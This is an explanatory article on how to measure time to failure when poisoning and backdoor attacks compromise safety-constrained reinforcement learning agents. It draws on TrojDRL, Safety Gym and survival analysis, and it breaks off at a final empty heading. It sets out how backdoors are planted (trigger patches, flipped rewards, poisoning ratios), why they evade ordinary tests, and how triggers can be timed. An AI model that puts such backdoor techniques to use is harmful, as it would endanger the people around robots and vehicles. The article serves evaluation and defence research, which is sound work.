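# Measuring how quickly poisoning and backdoor attacks compromise reinforcement learning agents

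## Poisoned agents and safety violations

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that scored well. Developers use the method for robots, self-driving vehicles and stock trading, where a bad decision can injure people or lose money. Many developers therefore add safety constraints, which rule out certain behaviour however well it would score.

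An attacker who can interfere with training can undermine an agent's safety constraints. The agent may work normally until a certain signal appears, then do what it should avoid. Researchers who build such attacks to study them usually report how often the agent violates its constraints, and a few also report how soon it does so.

### A robot among hazards

A simple task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints, serves as an example throughout. A small robot in a flat arena has to reach a green goal area without touching any hazards, which are patches of ground that count as dangerous. Jiang, Liu and Kong used a version with three hazards in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In the updated suite described in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a new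 goal appears at a random position each time the robot reaches the old one.

The agent is the robot's controller, and the environment is the arena and everything in it. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (sensor readings such as the distance to the goal and the robot's acceleration) and picks an action, such as pushing forward or turning. The environment then moves the robot and returns a reward, such as a positive number if the robot moved closer to the goal. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely.

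An agent's observations can differ from the true state of the world. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give sensor limitations as the usual reason. An attacker can exploit this difference by falsifying a sensor reading, which can change what the robot does without anyone touching the robot or the arena.

An episode is one run of the task from start to end. The horizon, T, is the maximum number of time steps in an episode, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. The standard policy is the one produced by training without interference, and it is the baseline for judging a compromised policy.

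### How a backdoor gets into a policy

Poisoning means tampering with the observations, actions or rewards from which an agent learns. The crudest kind ruins the training, and the owner soon notices the failure, for example when a robot cannot find its goal. A backdoor is harder to notice because the behaviour that the attacker plants during training stays dormant until a particular observation or situation, called the trigger, activates it. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives correctly except when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it.

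*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only a small number of training steps. The agents learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, and the trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner. In one version of the attack, the attacker picks a target action in advance. On the altered steps, the attacker adds the patch to the image and sets the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. The learning algorithm raises the probability of rewarded actions, so the agent learns to take the target action when the patch is present. Since the patch never appears in normal play, the network can learn this response without losing much of its skill at the game. When the patch appeared after training, these agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

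The same kind of attack works on the robot. Jiang and colleagues built an active backdoor triggered by a false reading of 5 on the acceleration sensor, and altered the rewards to favor heading for a hazard whenever that reading was present. They also built passive backdoors, which need no false reading because they fire in a situation the robot meets by itself, such as coming close to a hazard. The difference between the two types matters for the later discussion of timing.

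The poisoning ratio, ε, is one measure of the attacker's power. It is the share of training steps that the attacker may tamper with. Jiang and colleagues trained each policy for 10 million steps and set ε between 0.005 and 0.02, which allows the attacker between 50,000 and 200,000 steps. Once the attacker has used up the allowance, the rest of training is untouched. Kiourti and colleagues needed only 20,000 poisoned steps out of 80 million for their targeted attacks, a ratio of 0.00025.

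The other quantity is the attacker's access to training. A strong attacker can change both the agent's actions and the data it receives, while a weak attacker can change only the data. "Strong" and "weak" describe this access, not the damage done. Kiourti and colleagues give a practical scenario for each. The strong attacker is a company to which the victim has outsourced all of the training. The weak attacker has built or altered the simulator in which the victim trains an agent, and so controls only the observations and rewards it produces. In the robot task, a strong attacker can drive the robot into a hazard during training and reward it for being there, whereas a weak attacker has to wait until the robot enters the hazard on its own. In *TrojDRL*, neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the network architecture.

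### Why ordinary tests miss it

Before deploying the robot, its owner would run some test episodes. Those episodes almost never contain the trigger, because the attacker chose it to be rare or controls when it appears. So the tests exercise only the part of the policy that the attacker tried to leave unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues explicitly require that, without the trigger, the poisoned policy earn nearly the same expected reward as the standard one. They also require the standard policy to perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, a drop in performance might occur only because a strange patch on the screen confuses any network.

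*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measured how well an attack meets the first condition in six environments, including a car navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium suite. The poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. The lowest figure came from the car task, where the standard deviation was 25.4%, so the owner could not distinguish a 3.5% shortfall from normal variation.

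Counting safety violations, however, is a stricter test than measuring return. Jiang and colleagues counted violations with and without the trigger, for their own attacks and for a version of *TrojDRL* that they adapted to the robot. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation for strong attackers with ε = 0.02. In the Push task, the robot has to push a box to the goal. In the Circle task, it has to move fast inside a circle without hitting the walls.

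| Task | Attack | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Jiang and colleagues, active | 60.0% | 13.0% |
| Goal | TrojDRL, adapted | 35.6% | 16.6% |
| Push | Jiang and colleagues, active | 97.8% | 26.8% |
| Push | TrojDRL, adapted | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Circle | TrojDRL, adapted | 9.6% | 9.2% |

The last two rows are failed backdoors, for opposite reasons. In Push, the adapted attack produced a robot that hits hazards constantly, even without the trigger, so any test would catch it. In Circle, the trigger made almost no difference. The active attack on the Goal task is much closer to a working backdoor, but its violation rate without the trigger is still high, at 13.0%. It is hard to tell how much of that comes from the poisoning, because Jiang and colleagues tabulate no violation rate for a standard policy. The rate without the trigger rose from 10.1% at the smallest poisoning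 ratio to 13.0% at the largest, which suggests that poisoning interferes somewhat with normal training, though the spreads of the two figures overlap. An owner who insisted on near-zero violations would reject this policy without suspecting a backdoor, but one used to a rate of 10% might well accept it.

### Two ways to state a safety constraint

All of this assumes an agreed definition of "violation". Two definitions are common, and the same robot can commit a violation under one but not the other.

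The first attaches a cost to unsafe steps and limits the total. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for agents that must stay safe while they learn. Its usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

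$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}\,] \;\le\; B$$

Here π is the policy, c_t is the cost the agent incurs at step t, B is the budget, and E is the average over many episodes. For the robot, c_t could be 1 on every step inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere.

Because the budget applies to an average, it permits some unsafe behaviour. Suppose the budget B is 5. One robot spends 5 steps in a hazard in every episode, and another spends 50 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the others. Both have an expected cost of 5, so both satisfy the constraint. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises the measure because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy can meet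 its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

Many versions of the formula also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a collision at step 0. The total therefore depends on when violations happen as well as on their number and size, and nobody can separate these effects afterwards.

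Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter variants. One requires the cost to stay under a limit at every single step. Another sets the cost to 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure. (This works if the agent can fail only once per episode. A robot that can drive in and out of a hazard would run up a cost above 1.)

The second way is to write the constraint as a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Jiang and colleagues used signal temporal logic, in which the robot's task becomes

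$$\varphi = F_{[0,T]}(d_g < r_g) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,T]}(d_c > r_c)$$

F means "at some point" and G means "always". The first half requires the distance to the goal, d_g, to fall below a threshold r_g at least once before the horizon. The second half requires the distance to the closest hazard, d_c, to stay above a threshold r_c the whole time. The rule has no violation budget, so a single step too close to a hazard breaks it for the entire episode.

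A rule of this kind also comes with a robustness value, ρ, which measures how comfortably an episode obeyed it. In the standard definition, the value for the safety half is the smallest margin that occurs anywhere in the episode:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\,(d_c(t) - r_c)$$

If r_c is 0.3 and the robot's closest approach to a hazard is 0.4, then ρ is 0.1 and the episode was safe. If the closest approach is 0.2, then ρ is −0.1 and the robot broke the rule. Only the sign of ρ matters for counting violations. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues call a robustness measure sound if a positive value always means the rule holds and a negative value always means it does not. Zero is ambiguous, and Jiang and colleagues count it as safe.

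They also used the robustness of the whole formula as the training reward, so the designer doesn't have to write one by hand. Counting violations requires the robustness of the G half alone, because the whole formula's value also turns negative whenever the robot fails to reach the goal. For example, a robot that sits in an empty corner all episode scores below zero even though it has harmed nothing.

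### What the usual measures leave out

The victim is most likely to watch episode return, so Rathbun and colleagues use it to test stealth. Kiourti and colleagues treat a drop in return under the trigger as a sign that an attack works. A drop does not show what went wrong, since a robot that spins on the spot can score as badly as one that hits a hazard. If the reward does not penalize hazards, a robot that goes straight through one may even score better than one that avoids it.

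Attack success rate measures how reliably the trigger activates the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues generate a normal episode, apply the trigger to every observation in it, and calculate the probability that the agent picks the attacker's target action. Their attack reached 100% in all six environments. But they count inducing the target action as success "irrespective of consequence". A left turn, for example, is harmless in the middle of an empty arena but can cause a collision beside a hazard. An agent with a 100% attack success rate may therefore have many collisions or none.

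The violation rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent breaks the safety constraint at least once, is closer to what people worry about. Jiang and colleagues computed it over 1,000 episodes for each task. An episode counts the same whether the robot clips the edge of a hazard or stays in the middle of it, whether it breaks the constraint once or twenty times, and whether the violation happens early or late.

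That last omission matters because intervening takes time. Suppose two poisoned robots each hit a hazard in 60 out of 100 episodes, one about 20 steps after the trigger appears and the other about 400 steps after. An operator with a stop button, or an automatic monitor that needs 50 steps to raise an alarm, could stop the second robot in time but not the first. Demontis and colleagues note that in autonomous driving, real-time constraints leave little opportunity for detection or recovery once an attack has begun. Both Kiourti and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues therefore report a time to failure alongside their other results. It measures how long the agent stays safe once the attack can act, which return, attack success rate and violation rate do not.

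## How time to failure is measured

To measure time to failure (TTF), a researcher runs the policy many times and records the number of time steps, τ, until the first safety violation in each run. The TTF is a summary of these times, normally their mean.

Measuring time to failure requires five choices: when to start timing, what unit to count in, which event ends the timing, which episodes to include in the average, and which summary statistic to report. Studies that choose differently can report very different times to failure for the same policy.

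### The TrojDRL protocol

The measure goes back to Kiourti and colleagues, who spelled out most of these choices. They used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and loses a life for missing the ball.

The researchers defined time to failure as the number of consecutive states in which the attacker has to insert the trigger before a catastrophe, which they took to be the loss of a life. In each trial, they picked a random state during a test game, put the trigger patch into that state and every later one, and counted states until the agent lost a life. They repeated the count from random states without the patch. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of both counts.

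| Policy | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 ± 12 | 660 ± 472 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 ± 12 | 621 ± 463 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 ± 14 | 741 ± 549 |
| Standard policy | 723 ± 371 | 613 ± 364 |

(In the untargeted attack, the attacker trains the agent to act at random when it sees the patch, instead of taking one chosen action.)

The 24 in the top row is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because poisoning might simply have produced a bad player that loses the ball that quickly with or without the patch. But the same policy lasts 660 states without the patch, which rules that out. The patch doesn't simply confuse any network either, since the standard policy lasts 723 states with it on screen. Only a planted response to the trigger explains low numbers in the first three rows of the left column and high numbers everywhere else.

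The standard policy lasted longer with the patch (723 states) than without it (613). The difference is probably due to chance, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't check this. With 30 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 95 states, and chance could easily explain a gap of 110. With 1,000 trials, the standard error would be about 16, and the gap would need another explanation. Without the number of trials, readers also can't tell whether the ranking of the three attacks, whose means differ by at most six states, is due to chance. Kiourti and colleagues treat the attacks as similar, which seems right. The gap between roughly 24 and 723 states is so large that the missing number of trials doesn't matter there.

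### How fast an attack could possibly be

An agent in Breakout can lose a life only when the ball comes down. Kiourti and colleagues point out that about 20 states pass between paddle hits, which is close to the times to failure measured with the trigger present. These attacks therefore cause failure almost as quickly as the game allows.

The lowest possible average time to failure is probably somewhat below 20 states. Trials that start at random moments start, on average, halfway through the ball's cycle, so an agent that always missed the next ball would last about 10 states, plus the few that the ball needs to leave the screen. Averages of 20 to 26 suggest that the triggered agents often missed the first ball and otherwise usually missed the second. The paper doesn't break down the trials to confirm this, but the standard deviations of 12 to 14 are consistent with it, because the times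 would vary less if every agent missed the first ball.

A balancing task shows more clearly that the environment limits how quickly an agent can fail. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents that play CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Without the trigger, the agent balanced the pole for an average of 495.33 steps. When the attacker held the trigger on, the agent pushed in one direction only, and the pole fell after 10.00 steps (left) or 10.67 steps (right). A cart pushed only left will drop its pole in about ten steps whoever controls it. The measurement confirms that the trigger has taken full control of the agent, but the physics of the pole determines the time to failure.

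For the robot among hazards, the minimum time to failure depends on the starting position. It is the distance to the nearest hazard divided by the farthest the robot can move in one step. If the hazard is 1.5 units away and the robot moves at most 0.02 units per step, no attack can cause a collision in fewer than 75 steps. An attack that averages 80 steps from that position is close to the fastest possible, but the same average would be slow if the robot started right beside a hazard.

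### When the clock starts

Kiourti and colleagues measure time to failure from a random state, so their result averages over good and bad moments for the attacker. The difference can be large. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), which studies agents that learn by copying demonstrations, gives the example of a trigger that makes a car accelerate, which may do little on a straight road but can be catastrophic in a sharp curve. The attackers in that study can therefore wait to trigger the backdoor until the agent is confident about an action other than the one they want. Such an attacker would presumably beat the random-start average, so the TrojDRL figure is a typical time rather than a worst case.

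The timing of an attack also matters for unpoisoned agents. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues disturbed the observations of normally trained agents and found that the damage varied widely with when the attack began. They also had to watch each game for a while before attacking, and the agent kept the reward it earned in that time, so even a powerful attack could not reduce the score to zero. Measuring time to failure from the start of the episode has the same problem, because it includes the harmless steps before the attack in the time the attack needed.

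When a trigger spans several steps, it is less obvious when to start measuring time to failure, because a researcher can count from the trigger's first step or its last. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes these sequential triggers from instant ones, such as an altered sensor reading. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the TrojDRL patch as the special case of a trigger with length 1.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) built backdoors of this kind for games between two simulated players. The attacker's player triggers the backdoor by standing still for between 5 and 100 steps, depending on the version tested, so the two starting points could differ by up to 100 steps. In the sumo game, the attacker's player waits until about 60 steps into the match to start the trigger, because a player who falls before any contact only produces a tie. Counting from the start of the match would add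 those 60 steps, more than the 40 steps that the deliberately losing sumo player needs to lose.

Jiang and colleagues define time to failure as the average time step at which the agent violates safety, but they do not say where the count begins. It could begin at the start of the episode for either of their backdoors. For the active backdoor, it could instead begin at the first false acceleration reading. For the passive backdoor, it could begin when the robot comes within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region, which triggers the attack. Suppose a robot with the passive backdoor starts at step 0, comes within 0.3 units of an unsafe region at step 180 and touches it at step 195. Its time to failure is 195 steps if counted from the start of the episode and 15 if counted from the trigger. The first number mostly reflects how long the robot took to get near the region, and the second how quickly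 the backdoor acted.

The paper gives conflicting evidence about when the step count starts. In the proofs, it starts at the trigger state. But the reported averages for passive attacks run from about 63 to 559 steps, which is a long time for a robot that is already next to a hazard. This suggests that in the experiments the count started at the beginning of the episode, though only the authors could confirm it.

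### What the clock counts

In the TrojDRL protocol, the trigger is present in every state after the start, so the time to failure measures both how quickly the agent fails and how many triggers the attacker has to insert.

Elapsed time and the number of triggers can give very different measures of time to failure when the trigger appears intermittently. *BAFFLE* (2022) compared two trigger schedules on poisoned agents that control simulated walking robots. One schedule showed the trigger for a single step every 50 steps, and the other showed it once for 20 steps in a row. Both altered the same number of steps, but the unbroken run did more damage, reducing the agents' returns by 54% to 65% on average depending on the robot. If an agent under the 50-step schedule fails just before step 200, it has lasted almost 200 steps but seen only four triggers. Elapsed time matters to a defender who wants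 to intervene before the agent fails, though an attacker who wants to stay hidden may care more about the number of triggers.

Steps also have to become seconds before anyone can compare them with a human reaction or a braking distance. The conversion divides the number of steps by the number of decisions per second:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{steps}}{f}$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) used robots that make a decision every 0.1 seconds, so f is 10. At that rate, an agent with the Breakout times would fail 2.4 seconds after the trigger appeared, against 72.3 seconds for the standard policy. A controller that makes 100 decisions per second would get through the same 24 steps in a quarter of a second. (A "step" may also cover several moments of the simulation. Atari agents, for example, commonly repeat each action for a few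 frames before choosing the next.)

### What stops the clock

The loss of a life is easy to detect. If the robot's safety constraint is a temporal-logic rule, the equivalent event is the first step at which the robot comes too close to a hazard. A cost budget is harder, because a single unsafe step does not exceed it. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose backdoors also target agents with safety constraints, calls an attack effective if the expected total cost with the trigger is above both the safety threshold and the expected total cost without the trigger. This gives a yes or no for the whole attack. Getting a time from the same data would require choosing between the first unsafe step and the step at which the running total exceeds the budget. For example, with a budget of 5 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a robot might clip a hazard at steps 40 and 41, then drive into another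 at step 300 and stay there. The first unsafe step is 40, but the total does not exceed 5 until step 303.

An episode can end before a violation happens. In one task from *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a small robot has to cross an intersection while another robot drives through it, and the trigger makes the first robot accelerate into the second. The episode ends when the robots collide, when the attacked robot gets across safely, or after 1,000 steps. Counting both safe crossings and timeouts as "no failure" hides the fact that a robot that ran out of time might still have crashed later, whereas one that got across could not.

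The choice of stopping event can even change whether an attack appears to hurt or help the victim. In Wang and colleagues' race between two humanoid players, the trigger cut the victim's wins from 47.1% to 9.9%, but it also cut the victim's losses from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the games ended in a tie. Time to failure could be measured in about a fifth of these games if failure meant that the opponent had won, but in about nine tenths if it meant that the victim could no longer win.

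Some failures don't happen at a particular moment. Ma and colleagues also attacked MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The normal agent reaches the top in 127 steps on average. With the trigger on, the car pushes constantly to the right and never gets there. MountainCar has no built-in step limit in their setup, so they stopped each test after 10,000 steps. The car fails in every run, but the only failure time they could record is the limit they chose.

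### Which episodes enter the average

Every trial in the Breakout experiment presumably ended in failure, since even the standard policy eventually loses a life. In the robot task, however, many episodes end without a violation. Leaving these episodes out lowers the average time to failure, and counting them at the full horizon raises it, sometimes by hundreds of steps. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether or how they counted them.

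Researchers can also drop episodes on purpose. In the moving-obstacle study mentioned above, robots sometimes started in positions where a collision was unavoidable, so the reported time until a collision included only robots that survived the first 2 seconds. The average was 85.4 seconds in the hardest environment, where the obstacle was a ball. Excluding early collisions is sensible for judging how well a robot dodges, because the policy didn't cause the unavoidable ones, but it would be a serious mistake when measuring an attack. At ten decisions per second, the filter would remove every failure in the first 20 steps, and the Breakout attacks caused many failures in about that time.

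### What the spread means

Papers also need to define the figure after the ± sign. In the Breakout table, it appears to be the standard deviation across individual trials. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 14, the times must be lopsided, since none can be below zero, so it would help to report the median too. Jiang and colleagues also report means with standard deviations, but one of their standard deviations is only 2.1 steps. Individual episodes of a task with a moving robot and several hazards would be unlikely to agree so closely. Their standard deviation more likely describes the spread between the averages of repeated runs, which shows how reproducible an average is but not how much warning an operator would get in any one episode.

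### A measuring procedure

The following procedure settles all five choices for a backdoor that the attacker activates. H is the maximum number of steps to wait.

```
Draw N random states from test games of the standard policy.

For each policy (poisoned, standard):
  For each condition (trigger on, trigger off):
    For each of the N states:
      start the game from that state; steps = 0
      repeat:
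        if the trigger is on, add it to the observation
        let the policy act once; steps = steps + 1
        if a violation happens:
          record (steps, "violation") and stop
        if the episode ends or steps = H:
          record (steps, "no violation", reason) and stop

Report N, H, the share of runs with a violation, the mean,
median and spread of the times, and the rule for including
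runs without a violation.
```

Using the same N states for all four combinations keeps a lucky set of starting positions from favouring one policy. This departs slightly from TrojDRL, which does not specify which policy's games supplied the random states. The count includes the first triggered state, as in the TrojDRL definition. Starting from zero would lower every result by one step, which is negligible for a result of 723 but is 10% of the CartPole result.

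The measurement needs two changes for a passive backdoor. First, the robot should have just entered the trigger zone in all N states, so that timing starts when the backdoor can first act. Second, because the trigger is part of the scene and can't be switched off, the poisoned policy has to be compared with the standard policy, started in the same places next to the same hazards. A good standard policy would usually steer away from a hazard, so if the poisoned one drives into it, the backdoor caused the difference.

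### Comparing with the standard policy

A time to failure of 24 steps means little to someone who does not know the game. Dividing the standard policy's time by the poisoned policy's time gives a number that is easier to interpret. For the strong targeted attack in Breakout, with the trigger on screen for both policies, it is

$$\frac{723}{24} \approx 30$$

so the poisoned agent loses a life about 30 times sooner. The poisoned agent's own time without the trigger could also serve as the numerator, and 660 divided by 24 gives about 28. The two ratios should be close if the attacker has left normal play intact, as they are here.

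The ratio removes the units, but it doesn't make different tasks fully comparable. The CartPole attack has a ratio of almost 50, but that doesn't make it stronger than the Breakout attack. Both attacks bring the agent close to the worst result possible in its game, so the ratio mainly reflects how long a good player survives compared with how quickly a bad one can lose. The standard version of CartPole also ends after 500 steps, so an average of 495.33 means that the normal agent was nearly always still balancing the pole when the episode ended. Its real time to failure is longer, and the true ratio is higher than 50 by an unknown amount. If the normal agent is a robot that never touches a hazard, the ratio has no upper limit.

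How to interpret a time to failure also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues report time to failure as "average steps to fail" and use a dummy player that takes no action as their baseline. They trained a player to lose as quickly as possible by reversing its reward and penalizing every step, then taught the victim to imitate that player after seeing the trigger. They wanted the victim to fail quickly because its network remembers the trigger for only a limited time.

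| Game | Player trained to lose | Dummy player | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 223.48 | 265.79 | 1.2 |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 53.56 | 109.87 | 2.1 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 62.96 | 71.68 | 1.1 |
| Sumo | 40.23 | 60.87 | 1.5 |

These ratios are much smaller than the 30 from Breakout, but they measure how much faster a player loses by trying to lose than by doing nothing, which already loses. They also describe the player used as a model for the backdoor, not the finished victim. For the victim, Wang and colleagues report only that most of 500 sampled games lasted 60 to 70 steps. Jiang and colleagues give no time to failure for a standard policy, so nobody can calculate a ratio for their attacks.

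### Recent studies

The CartPole result is the clearest measurement of time to failure in recent work on backdoors. Ma and colleagues don't use the term, and they present the result as a demonstration of what an activated backdoor can do. Other recent studies measure something close to time to failure.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) attacks robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a plan of 50 actions. It reports how often the first action matches the attacker's target and what share of all 50 actions match it. The first-action figure shows whether the trigger takes effect immediately. But the test uses 100 separate moments sampled from recordings, and the robot does not carry out the plans, so the test cannot measure time to failure.

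*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a coordinated manoeuvre by nearby cars as the trigger. Two manoeuvres both reach a violation rate of 100% on the easy driving tasks, but the poisoned agent's average reward is 7.16 with one and 17.36 with the other. If the agent collects reward as it drives, part of that gap may be because it crashes later with the higher-reward manoeuvre. Recording the time of the first violation in each episode would show whether it does, and the simulator already has the information needed to record it.

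## Why violation rate and time to failure can disagree

Each test episode of a poisoned robot either has a first violation at some step or ends without one. The violation rate is the share of episodes with a violation, while time to failure depends mainly on when those first violations happen. One attack can therefore have a higher violation rate than another but also a longer time to failure, even when both measures come from the same episodes.

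Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, shows when violation rate and time to failure disagree. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that medical studies need special methods because some patients have not relapsed or died when the study closes. Statisticians call these cases censored. A test episode that ends without a violation is also censored, because its time to first violation is longer than the episode by an unknown amount.

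### The survival curve

The survival function S(t) is the probability that an episode is still free of violations after t steps:

$$S(t) = P(\tau > t)$$

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that an agent has not yet failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The violation rate is the total drop by the horizon T, or 1 − S(T), so it depends only on the curve's value at T, whereas time to failure depends on the curve's shape up to T.

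The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of a violation at step t, given none so far. (The name has nothing to do with the hazards on the arena floor.) An episode survives t steps only if it survives each of them in turn, so

$$S(t) = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t))$$

If a backdoor steers the robot straight at a distant hazard, the hazard rate is zero until the robot arrives, then very high. The rate is probably lower and steadier if the backdoor only makes the robot ignore hazards.

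When every episode runs until a violation or the full horizon, estimating S(t) is easy: it is the share of episodes without a violation by step t. Episodes that stop early for other reasons need the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which updates the curve at each step where a violation occurs:

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here n_j is the number of episodes still running just before step t_j, and d_j is the number that have their first violation at that step.

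Suppose a tester runs ten episodes. Two have a violation at step 50, which drops the survival curve to 0.8. The tester stops four more at step 100 to free up the computer. Of the four still running, two have a violation at step 200 and the other two reach the horizon. Half of the running episodes fail at step 200, so the curve drops to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The estimated violation rate is 60%, although only four of the ten episodes contained a violation.

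The estimate assumes that the stopped episodes would have failed as often as the ones that kept running. Clark and colleagues call this uninformative censoring. The assumption is reasonable if the tester stopped the four episodes because they needed the computer, but wrong if the episodes ended because the robot had safely crossed an intersection and could no longer crash. In that case, the plain count of 40% is correct.

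### Two kinds of average

Calculating the full mean E[τ] from censored data requires further assumptions. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* splits the mean into a part from events within the observation period and a part from later events, which the data don't record. Researchers can calculate two other averages instead.

The conditional mean, E[τ | τ ≤ T], averages only the episodes with a violation. The restricted mean, E[min(τ, T)], averages all episodes and counts those without a violation as T, the full horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the restricted mean for clinical trials and note that it equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. When time is measured in whole steps, this area is the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(T−1), because min(τ, T) is the number of steps an episode begins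 without having had a violation.

If r is the violation rate and m is the conditional mean, then

$$E[\min(\tau,T)] = r\,m + (1-r)\,T$$

The conditional mean m depends only on when episodes failed, not on how many did, so it can disagree with r. In Breakout, r is presumably 1, so the two means are the same. The times to failure that Jiang and colleagues report for the robot could be either mean.

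The formula can also help check published figures. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes in which a language model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps, which counted as failure, or hold out for a larger one. They report that 82.4% of the agents held out and that the restricted mean was 16.47 steps. If holding out counts as 20 steps, those agents alone contribute 0.824 × 20 = 16.48 steps. That leaves nothing for the agents that failed, even though some of them lasted at least 14 steps. Perhaps the calculation counted a full episode as 19 steps, since the paper numbers its steps from 0 to 19. The failing agents would then have a more plausible mean of about 4.6 steps. When few episodes fail, nearly all of the restricted mean comes from episodes that reach the horizon, so changing the horizon by one step can matter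 more than everything the failures contribute.

### Doubling an attack's intensity

The simplest model in survival analysis is a constant hazard rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses it to explain why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks, which contain more steps where something can go wrong. If the hazard rate is p at every step, then

$$r = 1-(1-p)^T, \qquad E[\min(\tau,T)] = \frac{r}{p}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{p} - \frac{T(1-r)}{r}$$

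The table gives the results for a horizon of 500 steps.

| Hazard rate per step | Violation rate | Conditional mean | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 248 | 488 |
| 0.001 | 39.4% | 230 | 394 |
| 0.002 | 63.2% | 209 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 97 | 99 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 50 | 50 |

Doubling the probability of failure at each step from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the violation rate by 24 percentage points, but the mean time to failure among episodes that fail only drops from 230 steps to 209. A reader who saw only the times to failure would think the two attacks were nearly equal.

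Rare violations are spread almost evenly over the episode, so the conditional mean stays close to half the horizon however rare they are. At a hazard rate of 0.0001, it is 248 steps with a horizon of 500 and about 492 with a horizon of 1,000. A conditional mean near half the horizon may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the speed of the attack.

At the bottom of the table, going from 0.01 to 0.02 again doubles the danger and halves the time to failure, but raises the violation rate by less than one percentage point.

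### When the ranking flips

In the constant-hazard example, the measures give the same ranking of the attacks, but their rankings can differ when the attacks' survival curves have different shapes. Suppose the horizon is again 500 steps. Attack A causes a violation in 30% of episodes, always at step 20, and attack B causes one in 60%, always at step 200.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 30% | 60% |
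| Conditional mean | 20 | 200 |
| Restricted mean | 356 | 320 |
| Violations by step 50 | 30% | 0% |

A is ten times faster than B by conditional mean, but B is faster by restricted mean because 70% of A's episodes count as 500 steps, compared with only 40% of B's.

Each number is useful for a different decision. The violation rate, which is twice as high for B, is the relevant number for an operator who plans to leave the robot unsupervised. If every violation shuts the robot down until someone resets it, the restricted mean gives the average working time per run, and B is still worse, but by only 36 steps. A is much worse for an operator who can stop the robot 50 steps after the trigger appears, because stopping it then would prevent all of B's violations and none of A's. The conditional mean suggests this, but the last row of the table shows it directly.

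The ranking by restricted mean also depends on the horizon, T. When T is at least 200 steps, the restricted mean is 6 + 0.7T for A and 120 + 0.4T for B. At T = 300, A has the shorter mean (216 steps against 240), but the two are equal at T = 380, and B has the shorter mean beyond that. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that a difference in restricted means can change sign with the horizon if the survival curves cross. Royston and Parmar therefore ask researchers to state the horizon and suggest exploring others.

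### What the violation rate leaves out

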